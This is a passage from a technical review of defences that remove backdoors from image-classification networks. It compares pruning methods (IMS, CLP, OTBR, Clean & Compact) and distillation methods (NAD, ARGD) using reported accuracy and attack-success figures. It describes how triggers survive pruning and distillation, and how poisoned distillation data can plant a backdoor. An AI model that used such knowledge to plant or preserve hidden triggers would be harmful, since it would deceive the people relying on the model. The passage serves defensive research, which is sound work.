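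Compact networks were also difficult to prune without losing accuracy. On an EfficientNet-B0 backdoored with BadNets, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 65.6% with RNP and to 34.3% with ANP. More clean data did not reliably help. Against two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, RNP's accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as Li and colleagues enlarged the unlearning set to 5,000 images. They think more unlearning made RNP more likely to prune clean neurons by accident.

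### Invertible masks

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, add the opposite test. Besides removing the suspected backdoor channels, they remove the channels that only the clean task needs and see whether the backdoor behaviour remains. Their method is called Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS). It learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel, a and s, and combines them into two masks:

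mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and k = 20 makes it act almost like a switch. If s = 1, both masks equal 1 and the channel stays in both networks. If s = 0 and a = 0.9, the mask is almost 1 and its inverse almost 0, marking a channel needed only for the clean task. If s = 0 and a = 0.1, the values swap, marking a backdoor channel. Most channels have to be shared because neither half would work if the network were split cleanly in two.

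The defender begins by fitting a and s so that the masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inversely masked network disagrees. She then alternates between two tasks:

1. For each clean image, she searches for a change that makes the original network switch its answer and makes the inversely masked network give the same wrong answer. The inversely masked network lacks the channels specific to the clean task, so changes that fool it tend to work through the backdoor. They stand in for the trigger that she doesn't know.
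2. She updates a and s so that the masked network answers the altered image as the original network answered the unaltered one, while the two masked networks still behave as required on clean images.

The method therefore prunes channels based on their role in these artificial triggers. In most cases, the network assigned the altered images to the attacker's target class more often than chance. Attack success after pruning tended to be lower when the network assigned a larger share of these images to that class.

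Dunnett and colleagues ran 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning ratio on BackdoorBench, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They report accuracy loss as a share of the original accuracy, so a 6.5% loss is six percentage points for a network that started at 92%. The table lists median accuracy loss first and median attack success second.

| Clean images per class | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP | IMS |
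|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% / 29.5% | 0.0% / 51.4% | 0.0% / 71.1% | 17.3% / 5.6% |
| 10 | 6.2% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 25.2% | 0.0% / 80.6% | 9.8% / 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% / 12.4% | 0.0% / 16.7% | 0.0% / 80.6% | 6.5% / 4.2% |

IMS removed backdoors most reliably but lost the most accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues call its extra loss marginal, but a loss of 6.5% is much larger than one of 0.4%. RNP left a typical backdoor working more than 70% of the time. A defence that removes very little will also lose little accuracy, so the zero accuracy loss for ANP and RNP is not evidence that they prune precisely.

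Like ANP, IMS leaves the weights unchanged, so its losses in clean accuracy come from the masks alone. These losses shrink as the defender gets more images, which again suggests that she needs data to tell useful channels from harmful ones. They also tend to grow with the share of channels selected for possible pruning, at least on harder datasets. The rank correlation between this share and the loss ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 across four architectures on Tiny ImageNet, but was close to zero or negative on CIFAR-10. Less spare capacity on Tiny ImageNet could explain the difference, as it might for Fine-Pruning. The correlation may also arise partly because difficult backdoors need more pruning and removing them does more damage to clean accuracy.

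With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better than IMS on both clean accuracy and attack success. FT-SAM doesn't prune; it fine-tunes the network while limiting its sensitivity to small weight changes. Its median accuracy loss was 0.0%, and it left attack success at 3.3%. But with only two images per class, it lost 19.0%, slightly more than IMS.

### Do better signals save accuracy?

If better selection protects accuracy, ANP and RNP should lose less than Fine-Pruning in a fair comparison. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tests all three with 5% clean data. The next table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those from the papers that introduced ANP and RNP. All results are for ResNet-18, and each cell gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, followed by the remaining attack success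 rate. Losses on single classes can be far larger than the average.

| Test | Clean images | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang, 6 backdoors | 500 | 2.0 / 21% | 1.5 / 1% | – |
| Li and colleagues, 12 backdoors | 500 | 7.8 / 56% | 2.9 / 14% | 1.4 / 5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, 6 backdoors | 2,500 | 0.3 / 20% | 3.9 / 49% | 0.2 / 63% |

In the first two rows, each new method beats the older ones. In the third, Fine-Pruning loses far less accuracy than ANP and removes more of the backdoors than either of the other methods. Different protocols explain at least part of this reversal. For Fine-Pruning, Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer until accuracy fell below 80%, which guaranteed heavy damage to the network. Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed 20% and then fine-tuned for 50 epochs (passes through the clean data). They also used fixed thresholds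 for ANP and RNP on each dataset, whereas Li and colleagues adjusted theirs to the drop in accuracy. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench partly because such differences make comparisons unfair.

In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, Fine-Pruning's accuracy advantage was larger on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, Fine-Pruning lost 3.7 points of accuracy, RNP 8.4 and ANP 25.3. RNP removed more backdoors, leaving attack success at 11% compared with 33% for Fine-Pruning, so some of its extra loss may come from more thorough removal. That can't explain ANP's loss, since ANP left attack success at 81%. These results agree with an earlier review by Dunnett and colleagues, which found that later pruning methods rarely improved on Fine-Pruning consistently.

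Iwahana and colleagues also measured the quality of the signals directly. They used the trigger to record how much each neuron's activation changed when it was added to an image, then checked how many of the most affected neurons in the layer before the classifier each defence had ranked highly. Among the existing methods, RNP agreed with this ranking fairly consistently on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet. Yet it removed backdoors much better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A good ranking is evidently not enough if the threshold stops the pruning too early, and RNP's tiny loss on CIFAR-10 suggests that this happened there.

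Accuracy fell most when Iwahana and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 33.8% with ANP and to 57.6% with RNP, but only to 91.4% with Fine-Pruning. The thresholds for ANP and RNP may have been poorly suited to ResNet-50. Both methods also lack a repair step like Fine-Pruning's fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues added one to RNP for the backdoor with 250 poisoned images, it recovered 21 of the 36 percentage points of accuracy lost to pruning.

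## Pruning when the defender has no clean data

Every method described so far uses clean images to decide which channels to keep. A defender may have none, for example because the training data are medical or financial records she is not allowed to see. She then has to work from the network's weights alone, or from inputs she generates herself.

### Finding sensitive channels from the weights

A trigger is a slight change to the input that completely changes the network's answer. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that some channels in a backdoored network should therefore be unusually sensitive to changes in the input, and that this should be detectable from their weights. Their method, Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), deletes the most sensitive channels in each layer.

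A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Formally, it is the smallest number L for which every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant equals the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖ here. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper limit for the whole chain, so for channel k in layer l:

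Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ ‖W_k‖ · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖

Here W_k contains the channel's own weights. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so ‖W_k‖ is enough to rank them. Computing this norm exactly for a convolution would require a very large matrix, so Zheng and colleagues reshape the channel's weights into a small matrix, with one row per input channel, and use its largest singular value as an approximation.

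Batch normalisation also affects sensitivity. In a trained network, it divides each channel's output by a stored standard deviation, √v_k, and multiplies it by a learned scale, γ_k. CLP folds both steps into the weights:

score of channel k = ‖W_k‖ · |γ_k| / √v_k

CLP then prunes every channel whose score exceeds μ + u·s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. The defender chooses u, which Zheng and colleagues set to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The method needs no images and no retraining, and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

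Take an invented layer with 20 channels:

| Score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of channels | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.48. With u = 3, the limit is 2.57 and CLP prunes only the channel that scores 3.0. With u = 1, the limit is 1.60, so CLP also prunes the channel that scores 1.8. With u = 5, the limit is 3.54 and CLP prunes nothing. We cannot tell from the scores whether the channel at 1.8 belongs to the backdoor or detects something useful.

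If the backdoor instead occupies two channels, so that the channel that scored 1.8 also scores 3.0, the mean rises to 1.18 and the standard deviation to 0.62. With u = 3, the limit is now 3.04, and CLP prunes neither channel. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean, so a cut-off of 3 never removes more than 10% of a layer. This limits both the damage to clean accuracy and the size of the backdoor CLP can remove. Wu and colleagues found that attack success rates after CLP were mostly higher when attackers had poisoned more of the data. They suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor in these cases.

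Zheng and colleagues tested their idea on a BadNets network by measuring how much each channel's activation changed when they added the trigger. Channels with large changes usually had high scores. However, Dunnett and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that most channels react to the trigger to some extent and do not form two distinct clusters, so there may be no cut-off that cleanly separates the backdoor channels from the rest.

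### The original results and two later tests

In the original experiments, CLP lost less clean accuracy than fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or ANP, although those methods had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) and *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later compared CLP with their own data-free defences. The table gives averages over the backdoors in each test. All three teams used 18-layer residual networks, but Lin and colleagues used the PreAct-ResNet18 variant.

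| Dataset | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CLP | Points lost | Attack success after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zheng and colleagues, 7 backdoors | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0.7 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Phan and colleagues, 6 backdoors | 93.7% | 89.3% | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lin and colleagues, 7 backdoors | 92.3% | 90.1% | 2.2 | 75.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Zheng and colleagues, 7 backdoors | 63.4% | 62.4% | 1.0 | 1.9% |
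| Tiny ImageNet | Lin and colleagues, 5 backdoors | 56.3% | 56.2% | 0.1 | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Phan and colleagues, 4 backdoors | 70.1% | 51.4% | 18.7 | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lin and colleagues, 4 backdoors | 66.4% | 55.5% | 10.9 | 90.7% |

As with ANP, all of these losses come from pruning. In Phan and colleagues' test, CLP removed the backdoors about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell four times as much on CIFAR-100. Fine-Pruning also did more damage on a dataset with many classes. Lin and colleagues measured only a tiny loss on Tiny ImageNet, but CLP left most of those backdoors working, so their result doesn't contradict this pattern.

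CLP's effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the architecture. The extended version of Lin and colleagues' *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) also reports that, on an ordinary ResNet-18, CLP cut BadNets' success rate from 94.8% to 9.0% and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. On PreAct-ResNet18, the same attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time after CLP. PreAct-ResNet18 puts batch normalisation before each convolution rather than after it, so the convolution and normalisation layers may not pair up in the way that CLP's score assumes.

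### Choosing a cut-off without measurements

Zheng and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and attack success for a range of cut-offs. As they lowered the cut-off u, attack success usually fell to almost zero well before clean accuracy began to drop, and any u between those two points would have worked. This range included all values from 3 to 5 for the Blended attack and was narrowest for a clean-label attack. With u close to zero, CLP prunes so many channels that the network's answers become arbitrary, and for some attacks the success rate rose back towards 100%.

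Zheng and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt their claim that CLP is robust to the choice of u. The best value for VGG-16, an older type of image network, was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. They recommend a general range of 3 to 4 but used 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues varied the pruning hyperparameters of CLP and ANP and report "very strong impacts" on clean accuracy and attack success.

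The safe range also depends on how the attacker trained the network. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares ordinary supervised training with contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. Cut-offs from 1.8 to 6.5 worked against a backdoor in the supervised network, but only 2.2 to 3.0 worked against its counterpart in the contrastive network, and accuracy fell by about five points. The researchers found the best cut-off by measuring accuracy at many values of u and looking for the bend in the curve. This requires labelled clean images, so a defender without clean data could not use the same procedure.

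A defender who uses Fine-Pruning can at least watch clean accuracy fall as she deletes inactive neurons. With CLP and no data, she can see only the scores and the number of channels pruned. Two cases from the experiments by Lin and colleagues show how badly this can go:

- On Tiny ImageNet with BadNets, CLP lost 0.3 points of accuracy and the attack still succeeded every time.
- On CIFAR-100 with WaNet, accuracy collapsed from 64.0% to 25.9%, and the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time.

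She would not know about either failure. She could compare the pruned network's answers with the original's on synthetic images, which would probably reveal a collapse as severe as the second one. But the comparison would not show whether the backdoor was gone, and she could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

### Merging the pruned network with the original

Lin and colleagues prune much more aggressively and then repair the damage without data. To find the neurons to prune, their method, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), first trains the network to increase its error on random noise with random labels, a step they call random unlearning. Their 2024 method did this with clean images. OTBR then adds up the absolute weight changes for each neuron and prunes the 5% of neurons with the largest totals.

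Noise can replace clean images because unlearning on either leaves the network in a similar state. The first few steps of unlearning on noise lower both clean accuracy and attack success. After more steps, clean accuracy is low but attack success is high, as with clean images. The neurons whose weights change most during unlearning on noise also tend to change most when the network unlearns triggered images.

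The next step fills the gaps with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one arrangement to another. In each layer, the material is the pruned network's weights. Every surviving neuron supplies an equal share, and every position in the original layer receives a share in proportion to how much its weights changed during unlearning. Moving weights between two neurons costs more the more their weights differ. The solution gives a mixture of surviving neurons for each position, so the suspect positions receive weights from similar neurons that the pruning spared. OTBR then averages the result with the original network:

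final weights = λ · transported weights + (1 − λ) · original weights

The default λ is 0.5. Lin and colleagues also tried averaging the pruned and original networks directly, without transport. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and attack success second. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

| Attack | Original | After pruning alone | After plain averaging | After transport and averaging |
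|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 93.5% / 99.9% | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by an average of 30.5 points, but the merged networks ended up only 3.9 points below the originals. The process used no clean images, so the merged networks could not have relearned the task. The recovered accuracy must have come from the original weights, including those of the pruned neurons, which return at half strength. As in the 2024 experiments by Lin and colleagues, most of the accuracy lost to pruning does not show in the final figure.

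Still, removing these backdoors by pruning does not in general require losing 30 points of clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues pruned the same fraction in every case, and SSBA's success rate fell to 0.02%, so pruning less might have been enough. Pruning with noise may also identify the backdoor's neurons less accurately than pruning with clean images.

Over 16 combinations of attack and dataset, OTBR lost an average of 3.0 points of accuracy and always reduced attack success to below 11%. Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if it loses less than ten points of accuracy and leaves attack success under 20%, which is a fairly lenient standard. OTBR met it in all 16 cases, CLP in two, and ANP, which had 5% clean data, in ten.

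One result in the extended version is close to a test on a network without a backdoor. With 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, BadNets had a success rate of only 1.2% before any defence, but OTBR still lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 90.8%. A defender with no data would lose this accuracy without knowing whether the network had a backdoor.

Lin and colleagues studied OTBR's settings on a BadNets network and found that pruning fractions from 5% to 25% and values of λ from 0.4 to 0.8 worked. These ranges may be narrower for other attacks, because pruning reduced accuracy far less for BadNets than for the other three backdoors in the table.

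### Cleansing a network and making it smaller

CLP and OTBR leave the network at its original size, at least as their authors tested them. The method that Phan and colleagues propose, Clean & Compact, removes the backdoor and also reduces the number of parameters. It uses a form of low-rank approximation called Tucker-2 decomposition, which splits each convolutional layer into components and gives each one a singular value that measures its strength. The method has five steps:

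1. Decompose every convolutional layer.
2. Weaken the components whose singular values are more than four standard deviations above their layer's mean.
3. Delete the components with the smallest singular values across the whole network until it reaches the target size.
4. Generate 5,120 synthetic images by adjusting pixels until the network assigns them to chosen classes and its internal averages match those stored in its batch normalisation layers.
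5. Train the compressed network for five epochs to agree with the original on these images, and to disagree with it on copies altered to cause errors. Only the batch normalisation layers change.

The altered copies in the last step substitute for the triggered images that the defender lacks. A backdoored network assigned most of these copies to the attacker's target class, so the compressed network learns to avoid much of the backdoor's behaviour.

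Phan and colleagues found that the strongest components in a layer caused much of the network's response to the trigger. Ordinary low-rank compression keeps these components, so it would probably leave such a backdoor in place. In Clean & Compact, step 2 does most of the backdoor removal and step 3 compresses the network, so their effects on clean accuracy can be compared. The figures below are averages over eight backdoors in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

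| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2 million | 93.8% | 95.5% | – |
| Cleansed, not compressed | 11.2 million | 92.2% | 2.1% | – |
| Cleansed, 2× smaller | 5.6 million | 92.3% | 2.8% | 1.41× |
| Cleansed, 3× smaller | 3.7 million | 91.9% | 2.4% | 1.61× |
| Cleansed, 4× smaller | 2.8 million | 91.2% | 2.1% | 1.83× |

Cleansing at full size lost 1.7 points. Halving the network added no measurable loss, and reducing it to a quarter of its size added about one point, or about a third of the total loss. But ResNet-18 is large for a task with ten classes, so compression might reduce accuracy more on a harder dataset. At full size, Clean & Compact lost 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 18.7 for CLP.

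Training on synthetic data recovered some of the accuracy lost in cleansing. For four of the backdoors, weakening the strong components lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, and training on synthetic images reduced that drop to 2.0 points. Training without first weakening the components left attack success between 79% and nearly 100%.

Phan and colleagues also pruned half of the parameters with ANP and CLP, and accuracy fell to about 10% in most cases, no better than guessing. This comparison favours their method, since ANP and CLP were designed to delete a small number of channels and include no retraining to repair heavier damage. Adding their synthetic-data training to CLP at its normal level of pruning reduced accuracy further, from 88–91% after CLP alone to 70–82%. They suspect that CLP had removed parts of the batch normalisation layers that the training needs.

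## Neural Attention Distillation and cleansing through a teacher model

To repair their compressed network, Phan and colleagues trained it to imitate the original. Other defences use this kind of imitation to remove the backdoor. The best-known example is Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, two years before Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. They designed it for image classifiers, though other researchers have since tried distillation on language models. NAD neither prunes nor shrinks the network, so any loss of accuracy must come from training.

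### How the method works

The defender needs a small set of labelled clean images. She then takes three steps:

1. She copies the suspect network and fine-tunes the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
2. She runs clean images through the teacher and through the original network, which is the student, and computes an attention map at several depths in each.
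3. She trains the student to classify the images correctly and to produce attention maps like the teacher's.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds strongly. NAD squares a layer's activations and adds them up across its C channels, which turns C grids of numbers into one:

M = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C²

It then compares the two networks' maps and adds the differences to the usual classification loss:

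gap_l = ‖ M_l(teacher) / ‖M_l(teacher)‖ − M_l(student) / ‖M_l(student)‖ ‖

loss = average over the clean images of [ L(student(x), y) + β · (gap_1 + … + gap_K) ]

- F_i is the grid of activations in channel i.
- M_l is the attention map after the l-th group of layers, and K is the number of groups (three in the main experiments).
- ‖ ‖ is the length of a map when its numbers are treated as a vector. Dividing by it leaves the pattern of the map and removes its overall strength.
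- x is a clean image, y is its label and L is the classification loss.
- β is the weight on imitating the teacher.

This invented example uses a layer with three channels and four positions. Channels A and B detect useful features, while C belongs to a backdoor whose trigger is in the bottom right corner. The table shows the student's activations on a clean image.

| Position | A | B | C | Sum of squares | Student's map, scaled | Teacher's map, scaled |
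|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In the teacher, fine-tuning has reduced channel C to zero and left A and B unchanged. The gap between the maps is about 0.10, and nearly all of it comes from the bottom right corner. The easiest way to close the gap is to weaken channel C, which also weakens the network's response to the trigger.

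### Why imitation on clean images can weaken a backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that clean images leave inactive. Li and colleagues argue that NAD does change them, because an attention map combines all the channels and so gives backdoor neurons a training signal even when clean images do not activate them. This is not strictly true when the map uses squared activations. The derivative of F² is 2F, so a channel whose output is exactly zero gets no direct signal. If channel C had been zero on the clean image in the example, the two maps would have been identical. The argument does hold for backdoor neurons that respond weakly to clean images, and these may be common.

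A comparison by Li and colleagues gives good evidence that combining the channels matters. When they matched raw activations channel by channel on a BadNets network, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. Matching attention maps instead reduced this to 3.8%, although accuracy fell by 0.8 points more. They suggest that the response to a trigger is scattered over many channels and shows up in the loss once the channels are added together.

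### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested NAD on WRN-16-1, a small image network with 16 layers. Five of their six backdoors were in CIFAR-10 networks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, TrojanNN and a clean-label attack. The sixth, a reflection attack called Refool, was in a network for German traffic signs. The defender had 5% of the training data. For comparison, they ran mode connectivity repair, which trains a continuous path of networks between two endpoint models and picks one network on that path.

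| Defence | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 80.6% | 2.9 | 37.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 80.5% | 3.0 | 67.0% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 79.8% | 3.7 | 25.6% |
| NAD | 80.8% | 2.7 | 7.2% |

NAD removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning alone and lost about as much accuracy. The 2.7-point loss therefore seems to come from retraining on about 2,500 images, not from imitating the teacher. Fine-Pruning's accuracy can't be used in this comparison, because Li and colleagues chose its pruning rate to match NAD's accuracy.

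Clean accuracy fell much further during NAD than the final figure shows. On a BadNets network, it dropped from 85.9% to 47.3% in the first epoch, then recovered to 77.9% after the second and 81.6% after the fifth. When Li and colleagues computed the attention map by summing absolute activations instead of squared ones, accuracy fell only to 68.8% in the first epoch, so the choice of attention map explains part of the drop. The high initial learning rate of 0.1 may explain much of the rest.

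The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Li and colleagues tried both the sum and the mean of the absolute activations, which differ only by a constant factor that disappears when NAD scales the maps. The two should therefore work equally well. After five epochs, accuracy was almost the same (81.46% and 81.50%), but attack success was 6.9% with the sum and 12.3% with the mean. Differences of a few points in attack success between single runs therefore mean little.

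Li and colleagues used a different β for each attack. Larger values removed backdoors more thoroughly, but at β = 50,000 the network lost more than 50% of its accuracy. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tune β to it, so Li and colleagues advise raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable threshold. Like the stopping rule in Fine-Pruning, this guarantees some loss of accuracy, even if a smaller β would have removed the backdoor.

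NAD also removed trojans much more effectively with more clean data. With 1% of the training set, it reduced accuracy by 4.7 points and left average attack success at 35.9%. With 20%, attack success was close to zero.

### How good the teacher has to be

Copying a teacher that still has a strong backdoor does little to remove the student's own. When Li and colleagues used the unmodified backdoored network as the teacher and a fine-tuned copy as the student, attack success fell only slightly.

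A teacher trained from scratch on clean data has no backdoor, but it is less accurate. Li and colleagues trained five such teachers, with different depths and widths, on the 5% of clean data. These teachers classified only 61% to 65% of test images correctly. Their BadNets students had attack success rates below 5% and clean accuracies between 74.5% and 79.1%, two to seven points below the 81.2% reached with the usual fine-tuned teacher. Even with 20% of the training data, a teacher trained from scratch lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points more than a fine-tuned one and attack success by only another 0.15 points.

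The fine-tuned teacher keeps most of its accuracy but usually also some of its backdoor. The student can end up with less of the backdoor than the teacher. Fine-tuning alone left the TrojanNN attack working 72% of the time, but NAD reduced this to 20%. One likely reason is that the student is trained to match only where the teacher responds on clean images.

This advantage can disappear if training goes on too long. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs, the student overfitted to its partly cleansed teacher. They recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, which happened after about five epochs. Repeating the whole distillation did not help and sometimes raised attack success by about two points.

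### Matching the relations between layers

NAD compares each of the student's attention maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare maps at different depths. Their method, Attention Relation Graph Distillation (ARGD), treats each map as a node in a graph and the distance between two maps as the edge that joins them. It adds three terms to the classification loss:

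- node loss = average of gap_l over all groups of layers
- edge loss = average over all pairs i < j of (E_ij(teacher) − E_ij(student))²
- embedding loss = sum over all i and j of w_ij · ‖M_i(teacher) − M_j(student)‖

Here E_ij is the distance between maps i and j of the same network once they are resized to match. The weights w_ij come from a small component that learns during distillation which of the teacher's maps are most relevant to each of the student's. The node loss is NAD's loss, so NAD is a special case of ARGD.

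For one image with a BadNets trigger, the teacher's edge values were 0.89 between groups 1 and 2 and 0.87 between groups 2 and 3. The NAD student's were 0.98 and 0.73, and the ARGD student's were 0.91 and 0.79, which are closer to the teacher's on both edges.

Xia and colleagues tested six similar backdoors on CIFAR-10, using the same small network as Li and colleagues. Before cleansing, clean accuracy averaged 81.7% and attack success 87.5%. The table lists clean accuracy first, then attack success.

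| Clean data | Fine-tuning alone | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.0% / 7.8% | 64.1% / 6.4% | 76.6% / 3.6% |
| 5% | 79.3% / 6.3% | 79.0% / 5.7% | 80.4% / 2.4% |
| 10% | 80.8% / 6.7% | 80.7% / 5.2% | 81.2% / 3.0% |
| 20% | 82.2% / 4.4% | 82.3% / 3.9% | 82.5% / 2.6% |

With 5% clean data, ARGD reduced accuracy by 1.3 points and NAD by 2.6. ARGD was more accurate for all six backdoors, so the difference is probably real. The edge loss accounted for 0.8 points of ARGD's advantage and the embedding loss for the other 0.5. With 20% clean data, all three methods slightly increased accuracy, and ARGD's advantage over NAD shrank to 0.2 points. The drops in accuracy at 5% therefore came mainly from the shortage of data.

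With 1% of the data, or 500 images, NAD lost 17.6 points of accuracy, while fine-tuning alone lost 5.6. Imitating the teacher seems to have done serious harm here, and Gu, Javidi and colleagues also saw NAD's accuracy collapse. Li and colleagues reported a much smaller loss with the same amount of data, but their networks also kept much more of the backdoor. A smaller β could explain both differences.

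*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* includes a third test of NAD, on a larger network. The next table compares the three tests, which all used about 5% clean data and six backdoors. Each cell gives the points of accuracy lost and the remaining attack success.

| Test | Network | Fine-tuning alone | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 2.9 / 37% | 2.7 / 7% |
| Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 2.4 / 6% | 2.6 / 6% |
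| *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.8 / 21% | 0.9 / 11% |

NAD's accuracy is within 0.3 points of fine-tuning's in every row, so with this amount of data, nearly all of the loss comes from fine-tuning. NAD's advantage in removing backdoors is less consistent. Xia and colleagues trained their fine-tuning baseline for ten epochs beyond the teacher's training, which may be why NAD hardly improved on it. In the third test, a clean-label attack still worked 53% of the time after NAD. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) similarly describes NAD as good at balancing accuracy and backdoor removal but not reliable across attacks, networks and datasets.

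### Starting again with a new student

In NAD, the student starts with the backdoor in its weights. Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, instead use the suspect network as the teacher and train another model on its predictions for clean, unlabelled images. They report that the distilled model performed as well as a model without a backdoor. In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), they also compare the two models' predictions on the training data to find the poisoned images, on which the predictions tend to differ.

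A new student has to learn the whole task from the images the defender has, which can lower its accuracy on clean data. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) distilled CIFAR-10 networks with ten different backdoors into a smaller network (0.2 megabytes instead of 0.7). The student was trained on 10,000 clean images, or 20% of the training set, to match the teacher's class probabilities. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to an average of 5.5%, but average clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 75.5%, with losses ranging from 13 to 22 points.

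This student really was a compressed network, but another result from Hong and colleagues suggests that its smaller size caused only a small part of the loss. They also trained students of the same size on large numbers of synthetic images. For one TrojanNN backdoor, the teacher's accuracy was 93.8%, and the student reached 77.5% with the clean images and 89.1% with the best synthetic ones. Size therefore accounts for at most 4.7 of the 16.3 points lost with the clean images, and most of the rest probably came from having too few images. On German traffic signs, an easier task, the same small student was 1.7 points more accurate than its teacher.

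The student trained on synthetic images also learned the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 99%. Hong and colleagues tried three ways to distil without the original data, and each passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors at success rates above 90%. Two of the methods search for images on which teacher and student disagree most, and they can rediscover the trigger because it causes such disagreement. The defender also has to trust any real images used for distillation. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) planted a backdoor in a student by poisoning the distillation data, although the teacher was clean. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), students distilled by a standard method kept most of the backdoor when their structure resembled the teacher's.

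In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) directly compared different starting points for the student. An encoder turns images into features, on which users train their own classifiers. The defender had 5% of the encoder's clean training data. The figures below are averages over three classification tasks, for the BadEncoder attack and a fine-tuned teacher.

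| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| The fine-tuned teacher itself | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student that starts as the backdoored encoder | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student first trained from scratch on the clean images | 68.8% | 15.3% |

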